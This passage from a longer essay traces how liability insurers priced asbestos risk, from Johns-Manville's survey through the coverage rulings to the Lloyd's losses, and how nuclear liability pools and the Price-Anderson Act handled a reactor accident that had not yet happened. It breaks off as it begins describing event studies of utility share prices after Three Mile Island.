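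Smith accepted that asbestosis was an occupational disease, but said that few people developed it and that asbestos work did not shorten lives. His company had X-rayed 708 workers at an asbestos mill and found definite asbestosis in seven, or 1%, and heavier-than-normal markings in another 50. Another company had retired 1,185 people under its pension plan in sixteen years, 180 of them early because of disability, and only six of those 180 had asbestosis. He told the underwriters not to trust reports linking asbestos to lung cancer unless the workers had breathed no other dust. He also thought the Canadian fibre common in North America was less harmful than the kinds Europeans used.

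The audience could have found the weakness in Smith's survey from his own figures. None of the seven men had developed signs of asbestosis in under twenty years of exposure, yet only 204 of the 708 workers had been there for more than ten years. It was too early for an X-ray to show anything in the other 504. The rate among those with enough service to be at risk was therefore at least 3.4%, and probably much higher. The survey also left out anyone who had already quit or died, and the pension figures left out workers who never received a pension. In 1964, by Morris's account, Irving Selikoff and two other doctors found evidence of asbestos in half of the 1,117 asbestos workers they examined.

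### The same company's liability insurer

While life underwriters listened to Johns-Manville's doctor, the company was buying liability insurance. For much of the period from the 1920s to the 1970s, its main liability insurer was Travelers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Travelers Indemnity Co. v. Bailey* (2009), a law firm's note on a later case. Travelers had stayed in aviation insurance through the lean years to gain experience, but it could not gain experience of asbestos so quickly. Most of what it knew about the dangers of asbestos came from Johns-Manville, its own customer, according to Quimbee's *Travelers Indemnity Co. v. Bailey*, a summary of the same case.

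Asbestos claimants later sued Travelers directly. According to *Travelers is Running Out of Rope*, by the lawyer Hartley (2014), they alleged that Travelers handled many of the early disease claims, warned nobody and kept writing policies that prolonged the insured company's sales. Travelers agreed in 2004 to settle for at least $445 million, then disputed whether it had to pay. A bankruptcy judge ordered it to pay in 2010 (Claims Journal, *Travelers Ordered to Pay $445M for Asbestos Settlements*, 2010). The settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true.

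Liability insurers may have kept selling for a more innocent reason. Workers generally could not sue their own employer and had to claim from workers' compensation insurance instead. A liability policy covered claims by outsiders, and the outsiders at risk from asbestos were mostly people who installed it, such as insulation workers in shipyards and refineries. Few of them sued. An underwriter could know that the dust ruined lungs and still expect a manufacturer's liability policy to cost little, because the cost depended on how many sick people would sue and win.

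### How one illness reached decades of policies

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, when asbestosis disabled him. He sued the manufacturers whose products he had used and died of mesothelioma before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against them. It ruled that manufacturers had to warn users of any danger an expert could foresee. By that standard, a jury could find that the danger had been foreseeable since the 1930s. The damages were about $79,000, but the reasoning applied to anyone who had handled the products. Conk (2018) credits such mass lawsuits against manufacturers with invigorating the law of injury claims.

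About 10,000 people brought asbestos claims between 1973 and 1981, and by 1990 there were 24,000 new claims a year, according to figures in Insurance Times. The manufacturers passed the costs to their liability insurers, which had mostly sold them occurrence policies. In 1966, American insurers had made it easier to claim on these policies for harm that developed slowly. They rewrote their standard policy to cover an "occurrence" instead of an "accident", and the new definition included injurious exposure to conditions.

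The courts then had to decide when asbestos causes harm. Suppose hundreds of insulation workers breathed a manufacturer's dust from 1950 to 1965 and fell ill in 1975, and that the manufacturer bought a new policy each year with a $1 million limit for all claims about its products. If the harm happens when the illness appears, only the 1975 policy applies and the insurers owe at most $1 million. If it happens while the workers breathe the dust, the policies of 1950 to 1965 apply and the insurers owe up to $16 million. If it happens continuously from the first breath to the diagnosis, all 26 policies apply and the insurers owe up to $26 million.

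Insurers hoped to pay for only one year of coverage, but most of the early rulings went against them. In *Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980), a federal appeals court divided the cost among the insurers that had covered the manufacturer during the years of exposure, with the manufacturer paying for any years in which it had been uninsured. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), another appeals court counted every year from exposure to diagnosis. It let the manufacturer choose one insurer to pay a whole claim, up to the policy limit, and left that insurer to recover shares from the others. A third court disagreed in 1982 and used the date when the illness became apparent. But according to MacKenzie's *The Lloyd's Litigation* (1996), the general effect was that any insurer that had covered a defendant at any time during a claimant's exposure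 might have to pay.

The courts' choice of which date triggered coverage affected the speed of correction more than the size of any award did. If all the courts had used the date of illness, occurrence policies would have worked much like claims-made ones. Under the other rules, insurers owed money on policies that had expired years earlier. The losses were also correlated, so thirty annual policies for one manufacturer diversified the risk little more than a single policy would have. The same few products had injured people all over the country, and the same rulings applied to many insurers at once.

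### Exclusions and the liability crisis of the mid-1980s

Johns-Manville declared bankruptcy in 1982. Over the next few years, exclusions for all harm from asbestos became common in new American liability policies. Some insurers had already excluded "asbestosis" in the late 1970s, but lawyers later argued over whether that word also covered cancers caused by asbestos. In 1986 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued a new general liability policy in two versions, one of them claims-made.

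These changes were part of a wider liability insurance crisis. In 1985 and 1986, premiums jumped and some businesses and town governments could not find cover at any price. Asbestos was one of several causes, including large awards in other kinds of lawsuit, so the higher premiums are weak evidence of what insurers expected asbestos to cost. The exclusions are better evidence because they applied specifically to asbestos.

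Nineteen American states sued, alleging that several large insurers and London reinsurers had illegally agreed on the new terms, including the claims-made form, and used boycotts to force them on the rest of the market. The Supreme Court let part of the case go ahead in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). In 1932, by contrast, a regulator had asked the aviation pools to stop competing on price. The claims-made form never caught on for general liability, and most businesses kept occurrence policies that excluded asbestos.

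Neither change affected the policies insurers had already sold. In the example above, a manufacturer with an asbestos exclusion in its 1986 policy could still claim on 26 older policies. By the time insurers excluded asbestos, most of the harm had been done and Americans were breathing far less of the dust. According to Morris, the federal workplace limit was 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971, and the limit set for construction in 1986 was 0.2.

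### Why new members of Lloyd's paid for policies from the 1950s

The insurers at Lloyd's of London, who had sold and reinsured large amounts of American liability cover, were wealthy individuals called Names. Each had unlimited liability for a share of the policies sold by the groups, or syndicates, that he or she had joined. A syndicate sold policies for one year and closed its books after three by paying the next year's syndicate to take over any later claims, an arrangement called reinsurance to close. That syndicate passed the liabilities on in the same way a year later, and so on.

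Someone who joined Lloyd's in 1982 could in this way become responsible for a policy sold in 1955. In *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), the English Court of Appeal described the policies of the 1950s and 1960s as "coming alive again" and found that many syndicates had set aside too little money for them from the 1950s to the 1980s. MacKenzie explains that everyone had expected no more claims on the old policies, so the price for taking them over included almost nothing for asbestos.

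Lloyd's syndicates had to price their old policies every year and find someone willing to take them on at that price, which few other insurers had to do. This was a weak check on mispricing because the policies usually went to the next year's version of the same syndicate, often run by the same underwriter using the same assumptions. The newest Names, who stood to lose most, depended on the syndicate's accounts.

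The market nearly corrected itself in February 1982, when a group of auditors wrote to Lloyd's about the "impossibility of determining the liability in respect of asbestosis" and asked for instructions. In March the deputy chairman, Murray Lawrence, wrote to the underwriting agents, and most syndicates went on closing their accounts. Some Names later accused Lloyd's of recruiting new members to share losses it knew were coming. The trial judge rejected this and called the later rise in claims "startling and unforeseen". According to Insurance Journal (2000), a member of the market's asbestos working party testified that nothing had been hidden and that the syndicates concerned had the information. According to Maitland Chambers' *Society of Lloyd's v Sir William Otho Jaffray & Ors* (2002), the Names lost their appeal because they had not proved that officials disbelieved their own statements.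 That finding clears Lloyd's of fraud but does not show that the closing prices were reasonable. In 1995 other Names won a negligence case against a managing agency that had wrongly closed several years of account.

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Part of this came from asbestos and pollution claims on old American policies, and the rest came mainly from current business, in what the trade called the spiral. Syndicates sold one another reinsurance against very large losses, then reinsured those promises with other syndicates in the same small market, so a catastrophe claim kept circulating until it reached a syndicate that had run out of cover. A judge heard that claims from the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster came to about ten times the net loss insured in London. MacKenzie does not divide the £8 billion between the two causes. The spiral underwriters had good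 records of storms and explosions but lost track of how much they had promised to pay, whereas the asbestos underwriters had promised a great deal without knowing what the danger was.

In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, for a premium of £14.7 billion. It also offered Names a fund of about £3.2 billion to drop their lawsuits. *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (Wilkinson and Hertz, 1998) describes two and a half years of work on the estimates, one of the most thorough such projects ever. About 40% of the liabilities were for asbestos, pollution and other health claims. The estimate soon proved too low, and Equitas added £1.5 billion to its asbestos reserves in 2000 and £1.7 billion in 2001, which brought them to £8 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Asbestos Claims*. By then asbestos, pollution and health claims were 70%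 of its liabilities. In 2006 a company in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group agreed in principle to reinsure everything and to provide up to $7 billion of further cover, according to HMRC's *Lloyd's Manual*.

### An estimate that keeps rising

Estimates of American insurers' asbestos losses have risen too. In 2001 the consultants Tillinghast-Towers Perrin put the total cost of American asbestos claims at $200 billion. They expected American insurers to pay 30% of it, overseas insurers 31% and the defendant companies the remaining 39%. AM Best has raised its estimate several times since, including by $10 billion in 2012, to $85 billion, according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*.

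| Year | Estimator | Ultimate cost to US insurers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Tillinghast | about $60 billion |
| 2001 | AM Best | up to $65 billion |
| 2012 | AM Best | $85 billion |
| 2025 | AM Best | $100 billion |

The two firms used different methods, so the useful comparison is between the AM Best rows. Those figures rose by more than half in 24 years, and nearly all of the rise came after insurers had stopped covering asbestos in new policies. On the 2025 figures, insurers have paid about $82 billion and hold $14.5 billion in reserve, which leaves about $3 billion unreserved.

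The causes of the increases changed over time. Around 2001 the new claims came mostly from people without cancer, many of whom had scarring but little disability. Tillinghast counted 50,000 to 60,000 new claims in a year against some defendants, up from about 20,000 in the early to mid-1990s. Bankruptcies added to the claims against the remaining companies, because claimants hurried to sue them before they failed too. The building materials company U.S. Gypsum spent $30 million on asbestos claims in 1997 and more than $160 million in 2000, then filed for bankruptcy in June 2001. By 2012 lawyers were concentrating on the sickest clients, especially those with mesothelioma, and awards had grown. An actuary could have correctly forecast how many workers would fall ill and still missed both changes.

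Insurers' asbestos losses do not appear to be over. AM Best reports that insurers recognised $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, 37% more than the year before and the most in five years. S&P Global Market Intelligence puts the losses at $1.27 billion, up nearly 29%, and reserves at $12.4 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). At the current rate of payment, reserves for asbestos and pollution together would run out in about eight years unless insurers add to them.

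### Ignored knowledge or changed law?

One common explanation for why liability insurers underpriced asbestos risk is that they ignored available medical knowledge. The other is that they priced the policies sensibly for the law of the time, and the courts then changed the law.

The medical and legal errors both matter because they multiply. Suppose a 1950s insurer covered a manufacturer whose products 1,000 people installed, and each successful claim cost $80,000, roughly what Borel's did. An underwriter who believed Smith's 1% and thought that one sick person in a hundred would sue and win would expect to pay 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $80,000, or $8,000. With Selikoff's figure of one half, the expected cost is $400,000. If half of the sick also sue and win, it is $20 million. (These figures are illustrative; an abnormal X-ray is not the same as a claim.) On these numbers, each error makes the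 price fifty times too low, so correcting only one would still have ruined the insurer.

The legal explanation is strongest for the oldest policies. An underwriter in 1955 could hardly have charged for *Borel*, let alone for a 1981 ruling that a manufacturer could claim the full cost from any insurer it chose. The legal explanation also accounts for why life insurers and liability insurers behaved so differently with similar knowledge. Workers' deaths directly raised life insurers' costs, but they raised liability insurers' costs only when courts held manufacturers liable, which courts rarely did for decades.

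Insurers' failure to price the risk is harder to explain after 1964, when Selikoff's results were public, and much harder after 1973. By then insurers had the medical evidence and a court ruling, *Borel*, that manufacturers had to pay, yet most kept selling occurrence policies without an asbestos exclusion for about another twelve years. Competition may account for some of this, since an insurer that insisted on an exclusion risked losing the customer. The manufacturers lost in *Borel* because experts had known about the danger for decades, so insurers who had followed the medical literature would have had some reason to fear such a case. They could not have foreseen its date, or the rulings on which policies would pay.

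Neglect of the danger therefore explains the policies of 1964 to 1985 better than those of the 1940s and 1950s, which became so expensive for insurers because of the coverage rulings.

The four dates for asbestos are:

1. First credible warning: 1918, when Hoffman reported that life insurers were declining asbestos workers.
2. First large loss: 1982, when Johns-Manville went bankrupt, though claims had been building up since 1973.
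3. First change in price or terms: the mid-1980s for general asbestos exclusions, and the late 1970s for a few narrower ones.
4. First run of years in which premiums covered losses: none for the policies that insurers had already sold. Later policies mostly exclude asbestos.

Asbestos exclusions became general about 67 years after Hoffman's 1918 warning. That figure slightly overstates the insurers' delay, because Hoffman was writing about workers' deaths, not lawsuits. The exclusions came about 21 years after Selikoff's study and 12 years after *Borel*. Even 12 years is longer than Lloyd's aviation underwriters took to sell their first policies, lose money and withdraw. In the third quarter of 2025, Travelers added another $277 million to its asbestos reserves.

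## Nuclear power from 1956: pricing an accident that had not happened

Unlike the insurers of asbestos manufacturers, who made little use of decades of evidence about a danger, the insurers of the first American nuclear power stations took the danger seriously from the start but had almost no evidence about it. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, which leaves intensely radioactive material in the fuel. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, and if the structure around the reactor then leaks, the material can spread over the surrounding area. In 1956 the United States had no commercial nuclear power station, so the only American record came from government installations, where no major accident had hurt a member of the public.

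### A request for $100 million

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. Butler's 1959 paper, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, reports that liability underwriters soon received serious inquiries about coverage limits of $50 million to $100 million, at a time when a $5 million limit was "a big deal". Butler guessed that all the world's insurers together would have offered $20 million or less on any one customer.

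In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the new industry, published an estimate, written mostly by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, of what a major accident might do. A complete meltdown of a large reactor might cause anything from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. Some of the experts consulted refused to put a number on the chance of such an accident. Others gave odds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

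With the highest figures, 1 in 100,000 and $7 billion, the expected property damage is $70,000 a year per reactor. With the lowest, it is a twentieth of a cent. The first figure is 140 million times the second. The underwriters of 1919 called their aircraft rates conjecture, but they could at least find out how often army pilots crashed.

### How insurers found $60 million

A group of leading insurers appointed by the commission toured government installations and concluded that only pools could supply enough cover. In the spring of 1956, insurers set up two liability pools, which worked closely together. By 1959, one had 141 member companies and offered up to $46.5 million per reactor, and the other had 105 members and offered $13.5 million. Reinsurers supplied about 30% of the money.

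Older American pools let members choose which risks to hand over. Members handed over the ones they did not want, and the pools lost money. The nuclear pools therefore required each member to insure reactors only through its pool.

The pools' members were risking far more on a single accident than ever before, and they could do so only if their other policies excluded it. From March 1958 they added a nuclear exclusion to businesses' liability policies, and from June to those of families and motorists. Reinsurers put the exclusion in their own contracts, so an insurer that left it out was likely to have no reinsurance. Insurers kept ordinary cover for uranium mining and for the radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. They removed silent coverage of reactor accidents about a year after the pools sold their first policy, without having faced a large claim, whereas removing it for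 asbestos took 67 years from the first warning.

The pools also guarded against slow diseases. Butler expected that radiation injuries might emerge even more slowly than the dust diseases insurers already knew. A pool policy ran continuously until someone cancelled it and had a single limit for its whole life. On those terms, the asbestos manufacturer with 26 annual policies of $1 million could have claimed at most $1 million, not $26 million. (The nuclear insurers may restore a limit that claims have reduced, and generally have.)

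### Price-Anderson and the $560 million cap

Private insurers would sell at most $60 million of liability insurance for a reactor. That was less than 1% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, and no utility could cover the rest with its own assets. In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell. In an early example of a backstop, the government promised to pay up to $500 million above that. Nobody would be liable for damage beyond the total of $560 million.

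The protection covered anyone who might be liable, including suppliers and the owner of an aircraft that crashed into a reactor. Victims could claim against a single fund, and insurers did not have to sell a separate policy to each supplier.

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, called the cap "completely arbitrary" in *Analysis of the Price-Anderson Act* (1980). The report explained that Congress had picked $500 million because a claim of that size would not seriously disturb the federal budget. That sum was 0.65% of the 1957 budget. Brookhaven's worst-case estimate was 12 times the whole cap.

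### Prices borrowed from bank loans

Butler described rating the nuclear risk as "flying by the seat of your pants". The pools looked for comparisons among very valuable things that were very unlikely to be lost, such as New York's suspension bridges and ocean liners, but learned nothing conclusive. They also looked at what banks charged for stand-by loans, which are promises to lend money if a customer needs it. Banks usually charged between a quarter and a half of one per cent a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. The pools' own quotes for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 a year to $364,000 for a large power reactor. The pools adjusted the price for the reactor's type, use, power, location and containment, the outer shell meant to hold in any radioactive release.

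The top quote, $364,000 a year, was far higher than the experts' odds implied. If a meltdown had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and used up the whole $60 million, it would cost the pools an average of $600 a year. The pools set aside roughly 70% of the premium for claims, which at the top quote would pay for a total loss once every 235 years of a reactor's operation. Part of the difference covered smaller accidents, but most of it must have been payment for tying up capital and for the possibility that the experts were badly wrong.

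The pools promised refunds because they were likely overcharging. They held the premiums set aside for claims for ten years, then returned whatever had not been spent on the industry's losses. The plan began as a way to avoid tax on the reserve, but Butler noticed that it would also correct the price if the rates proved too high. It had no provision for charging customers more if they proved too low.

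By 2018 the insurance pools had returned more than $782 million, or 62% of the reserve premiums paid from 1957 to 2008, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Customers got back 92% of their reserve premiums for 2008 but only about 21% of those for 1989.

In the earlier reactor example, 100 reactors had a 37% chance of running for ten years without an accident, even at an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. Insurers that refund premiums after ten years without an accident may therefore return money they later need. However, reserve premiums for 2008 to 2017 totaled about $700 million before claims, enough to cover one loss at the $450 million limit then in force.

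### The 1972 rating plan

Separate pools insured damage to the power stations themselves. McClure, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, reports that from 1959 to the end of 1971 these pools earned about $47 million in premiums and had losses of nearly $15 million. The loss ratio over this small record was about 32%, while a ratio of 66% would still have left room for expenses and profit.

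The insurers still opposed a general rate cut. The largest loss so far had been about $3.5 million, but many policies now had combined limits of $100 million, more than twice all the premiums the pools had ever earned. Engineers thought a melted core would probably cost $30 million even if no radioactivity escaped the reactor vessel. In late 1971 the insurers' rating bureau asked five actuaries to find a way to adjust prices for past losses while still allowing for a kind of accident that had not yet happened.

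The actuaries split each loss at $5 million, calling the part below that "normal" and the part above it "excess", and assigned half of the expected losses to each. Based on fire statistics, half seemed too much for losses between $5 million and $100 million, but the engineers and underwriters thought radioactive contamination justified it.

Normal losses over the past ten years got full credibility. Excess losses, measured over 20 years or since 1959 if that was shorter, got a weight of

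Z = P / (P + K)

where P is the premium earned over the period and K is $500 million. This is Whitney's formula from 1918 with premiums in place of a count of observations. The actuaries did not calculate K from any variance. They expected the pools to have earned $500 million by about 1982 and did not want Z to reach a half before then. The rate then changed by the factor

(normal + Z × excess + (1 − Z) × expected excess) / total expected

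in which every term is a loss ratio.

McClure's sample calculation goes as follows:

1. Normal losses of $15 million on ten years' premium of $45 million give a ratio of 0.333.
2. There are no excess losses on $48 million of premium since 1959, so that ratio is 0.
3. Expenses and profit take 33.6% of premium, so the total expected loss ratio is 0.664, and half of that, 0.332, is expected excess.
4. Premium of $48 million gives Z = 0.10, rounded to the steps of the actuaries' table.
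5. The factor is (0.333 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.332) / 0.664 = 0.951, a cut of 4.9%.

Thirteen years without one excess loss therefore reduced the expected excess by only a tenth. The actual reduction for 1972 was 7.7%.

McClure also tested the plan against accidents that had not happened:

| Losses in 1972 | Change from standard rates |
|---|---|
| One loss of $25 million | −0.2% |
| One loss of $50 million | +6.0% |
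| Several losses totalling $12 million, none above $5 million | +12.7% |

After a $25 million loss, which McClure called "thoroughly catastrophic" for the pools, customers would still have paid slightly less than the standard rate the following year. Several small accidents costing $12 million would have raised rates twice as much as a single accident costing $50 million.

The result for $25 million makes sense. By the end of 1972 the pools would have earned about $62 million in premiums, a third of which, some $20 million, was for excess losses. A $25 million accident has an excess part of exactly $20 million, so customers had already paid for one and there was no reason to charge them more. Giving the excess record full weight in the same formula would have been worse, because rates would have halved after a year with no large loss and risen by nearly 60% after a $50 million one.

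An accident is also evidence about how often accidents happen, but the 1972 plan made almost no use of it. Suppose an insurer with 100 reactor-years of experience thought there was a 90% chance that a reactor melts down once in 100,000 years and a 10% chance that it melts down once in 1,000. One meltdown would raise its estimate of the rate about eightfold. Under the plan, a $50 million accident would have raised the price by 6%. The actuaries prudently kept a reserve for a loss they had never seen and prevented wild swings in the price. But they had not found a way to learn about the probability of an accident, which entered their formula only through the decision to divide expected losses in half.

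The plan was weakest when no excess losses occurred. Z would then grow with premiums, and the discount would grow with Z, to about 16% in 1975 and over 30% in 1979. Most of that discount would have been based on the absence of an accident that was too rare to expect in so short a time. McClure asked for frequent reviews of the plan's assumptions.

### Three Mile Island as an insurance loss

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Representatives of the liability pools reached the state capital the next day. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* reports that the pools paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 people who had left their homes, and $92,000 in lost wages to 636. In 1981 they agreed to pay $20 million for economic harm within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last lawsuit ended in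 2003. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) puts total claims and legal costs at about $71 million, about half of the $140 million of cover available at the time of the accident.

The nuclear pools raised their limit from $140 million to $160 million in 1979, whereas aviation underwriters had withdrawn after the crashes of 1912. Arceneaux and colleagues, who rely heavily on the insurers' own account, say that prices rose only modestly. Pool representatives told the General Accounting Office that they still had no actuarial basis for judging nuclear safety. They said that one accident did not show that others would follow, and that even much higher premiums would not bring in more cover.

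The experts' calm is easier to defend than their reasoning. One accident in so short a record should have raised their estimate of the chance of another. But it also gave them their first figure for what a meltdown could cost the public, $71 million, which is close to the bottom of Brookhaven's range. The containment had largely worked. If accidents are more frequent than the experts thought but much cheaper, the right price may hardly change.

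The industry's total premiums rose from $20 million in 1979 to $32 million in 1983 and $60 million in 1987, according to figures in Arceneaux and colleagues, though the limit stayed the same. New reactors probably account for some of the increase. Three Mile Island and a jury's punitive award in the case of Karen Silkwood, who worked with plutonium, had also encouraged many more personal injury lawsuits. Most nuclear liability claims have come from workers, or from neighbours who blame routine releases of radiation for an illness, sometimes decades after the exposure.

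Premiums then fell to $32 million in 2000. They more than doubled by 2003, after the attacks of September 2001 had made insurers fear terrorism at reactors and the coverage limit had risen by half. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, when three Japanese reactors released radioactive material at the same time, changed neither premiums nor reserves, although one member left the American pool. American insurers therefore reacted more strongly to the 2001 attacks than to the worst reactor accident in a generation. They had some reason to, since none of their policies covered Fukushima and American reactors may differ from those in Japan.

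Three Mile Island had more effect on property insurance. The NRC feared that a utility might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site, so it began to require property cover, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. The pool that had combined property and liability insurance stopped selling property cover directly to American nuclear plants in the late 1990s. Utilities now buy it from their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is the only provider.

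NEIL aims to hold enough capital for two losses at its full limit, according to AM Best (2024). If that capital ran out, it could demand ten times the annual premium from each member, which it has never done. It also employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

### Who would pay for an accident now

In 1975 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act so that utilities would gradually replace the government in covering damage beyond what the private insurance pools paid. Each reactor owner had to promise a retrospective premium, due only if an accident anywhere in the country exceeded the private insurance. The NRC set the premium at $5 million per reactor, the most the law allowed. With 70 reactors, the premiums came to $350 million and the pools provided another $160 million, which left the government responsible for $50 million of the $560 million liability cap. That share disappeared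 as more reactors opened. Amendments in 1988 raised the cap to about $7 billion.

In 2025, the operator of a large American reactor had to buy $500 million of liability cover per site from American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to the liability pools. The average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. With a 5% surcharge and the initial $500 million of insurance, the total is about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide what to do about damage above that. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

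The cover has become cheaper. The highest quote of 1959 was 0.6% of the limit, and the average premium for a single reactor in 2025 was 0.2%, before any refund in either case. But insurers other than NEIL carry very little of the total. In 2019 they held 73% of the liability policies and NEIL held 27%. If those shares still apply, the outside insurers would pay at most about $365 million of the $16.3 billion, or 2%. The utilities would pay nearly all the rest, either through NEIL or directly. So after almost seventy years the commercial market has priced only the bottom of this risk, and the companies that create the danger insure one another for most of what lies above it. (Some writers now suggest copying this arrangement for AI developers.)

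The older arrangement still applies to reactors of less than 100 megawatts. Their operators need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that amount up to a total of $560 million, the same cap as in 1957. Six 77-megawatt reactors at one plant could share a single policy. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, writes that insurance for the new designs is still highly specialised and short of capacity, and that the rules date from the era of large reactors cooled by ordinary water.

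### The date that nobody can fill in

The four dates for American nuclear power are:

1. First credible warning: March 1957, the Brookhaven estimates, though insurers had taken the danger seriously since at least 1956.
2. First large loss: 1979, Three Mile Island. The catastrophe that the pools were formed to insure has not happened in the United States.
3. First change in price or terms: 1958, the nuclear exclusions in ordinary policies. The first plan to adjust property prices by experience came in 1972, and its first effect was a reduction.
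4. First run of years in which premiums covered losses: unknown.

The loss record gives little evidence for the fourth date, when the price became adequate. Nuclear liability insurers collected about $2.5 billion from 1957 to 2017 and had paid about $522 million in claims by the end of 2018, a loss ratio of roughly 21%. For aircraft hulls, five years at such a ratio were enough to show that the price had become adequate, but most of the nuclear premium was for an accident that has not occurred. A price ten times too high and one somewhat too low could both have produced the same sixty-year record.

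Insurers also changed their terms 21 years before the first large loss, whereas in aviation the losses came first. They could act early because the prospect of a reactor accident frightened them enough to rely on an estimate, and because Congress was willing to cover the risk they refused. Shareholders in nuclear utilities could not exclude any risk, and had to wait until Three Mile Island to reprice it.

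### Does the cap hide a subsidy?

When an operator's liability is capped, it does not have to buy insurance for damages above the cap. Economists have tried to estimate what that insurance would cost.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a statistical curve of possible damages to the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They then measured how much of the curve lay above the liability cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap, or $33 million in 2001 prices. Heyes and Liston‐Heyes (1998), in a comment under the same title, replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would make it $3 million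 to $8 million in 2001 prices. An error in reading the contracts matters so much because the curve extrapolates from losses of a few hundred million dollars, which insurers price, to losses of billions, which they do not.

The General Accounting Office estimated a much smaller sum in 1975, between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor in 2001 prices, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

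Heyes later disowned both academic estimates, including his own. In the policy magazine Regulation (2002), he pointed out that the method assumes someone inside the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote, and he called this "symmetric ignorance". The history of the pools supports him. The premiums that Dubin and Rothwell used as data descended from rates set by rough judgment in the 1950s. In 1980 the pools themselves said they had no actuarial basis for judging nuclear safety, so even a correct reading of the contracts could not reveal the true odds.

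Heyes himself guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from half a cent to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but he did not show how he reached that range. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even half a cent per kilowatt-hour comes to about $40 million, more than the $33 million that Dubin and Rothwell estimated under the higher cap.

Risk studies by American reactor operators put the off-site cost of the most severe accidents at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The highest figure exceeds today's liability cap by about $41 billion. If such an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, a rough calculation puts the expected cost to the public at about $400,000 per reactor a year, close to the 1975 estimate. For the expected cost to reach $33 million, the chance would have to be about 1 in 1,200. Damage on the scale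 of Fukushima, which the American Nuclear Society puts at more than $200 billion, would make the expected cost several times higher and the chance needed to reach $33 million several times lower.

But insurers may charge far more than the expected cost. The pools' top quote in 1959 was hundreds of times what the experts' odds implied, and in 1980 the pools said that no premium would attract much more cover. Much of the disagreement over the subsidy comes from using the word for two different amounts. The public's expected loss may be modest, while the price of unlimited private insurance may be enormous or may not exist.

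Rothwell later concluded that the act had involved "no direct subsidy", in an article quoted by *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that without the act, a utility would insure what it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets. Victims would then have less to claim on than they do now, when every other utility must contribute. This is a good argument that the act protects the public better than ordinary law would, but it does not show that operators pay for the risk they create. Under either system, others bear the largest losses without charging for them, so that part of the risk is mispriced by definition.

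Investors behave as if the protection were valuable. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japanese institutions to finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because the institutions feared being liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report. American officials assured them that they would not be liable, but had not put the promise into legal terms.

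## Share and bond prices from 1979: fast after an accident, limited before one

Shareholders who think a company has become riskier can sell within minutes, while insurers usually have to wait until a policy comes up for renewal. Securities markets might therefore correct mispriced risk much faster than insurers, and after accidents they often have. Investors have sometimes identified the company at fault months before an official inquiry did. Before accidents, however, investors have been about as unprepared as insurers, and they have less reason than insurers to care about harm to outsiders.

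### What investors in aviation were buying in 1928

Sweeney thought the aviation share boom of 1928 was partly sound, even though underwriters were still setting nearly all rates by judgment. American factories were building four times as many aircraft as in 1925, and pilots were flying five times as many miles. Airlines had more trouble getting early delivery of a $60,000 Fokker than motorists had getting a new Ford immediately. Sweeney admitted that much of the buying was speculative.

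The evidence so far was about demand. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so a crash affects the share price only as far as it changes those profits. The underwriter's price depends on the crash alone. So an airline's shares could be sensibly priced while its insurance was far too cheap, and the cheap insurance would make the shares worth more. To find out what investors think of a danger, economists look for days when news about it arrives and little else changes.

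### Utility shares after Three Mile Island

The usual method is the event study. The economist first estimates how a share normally moves with the whole market, then subtracts that from what the share did after the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

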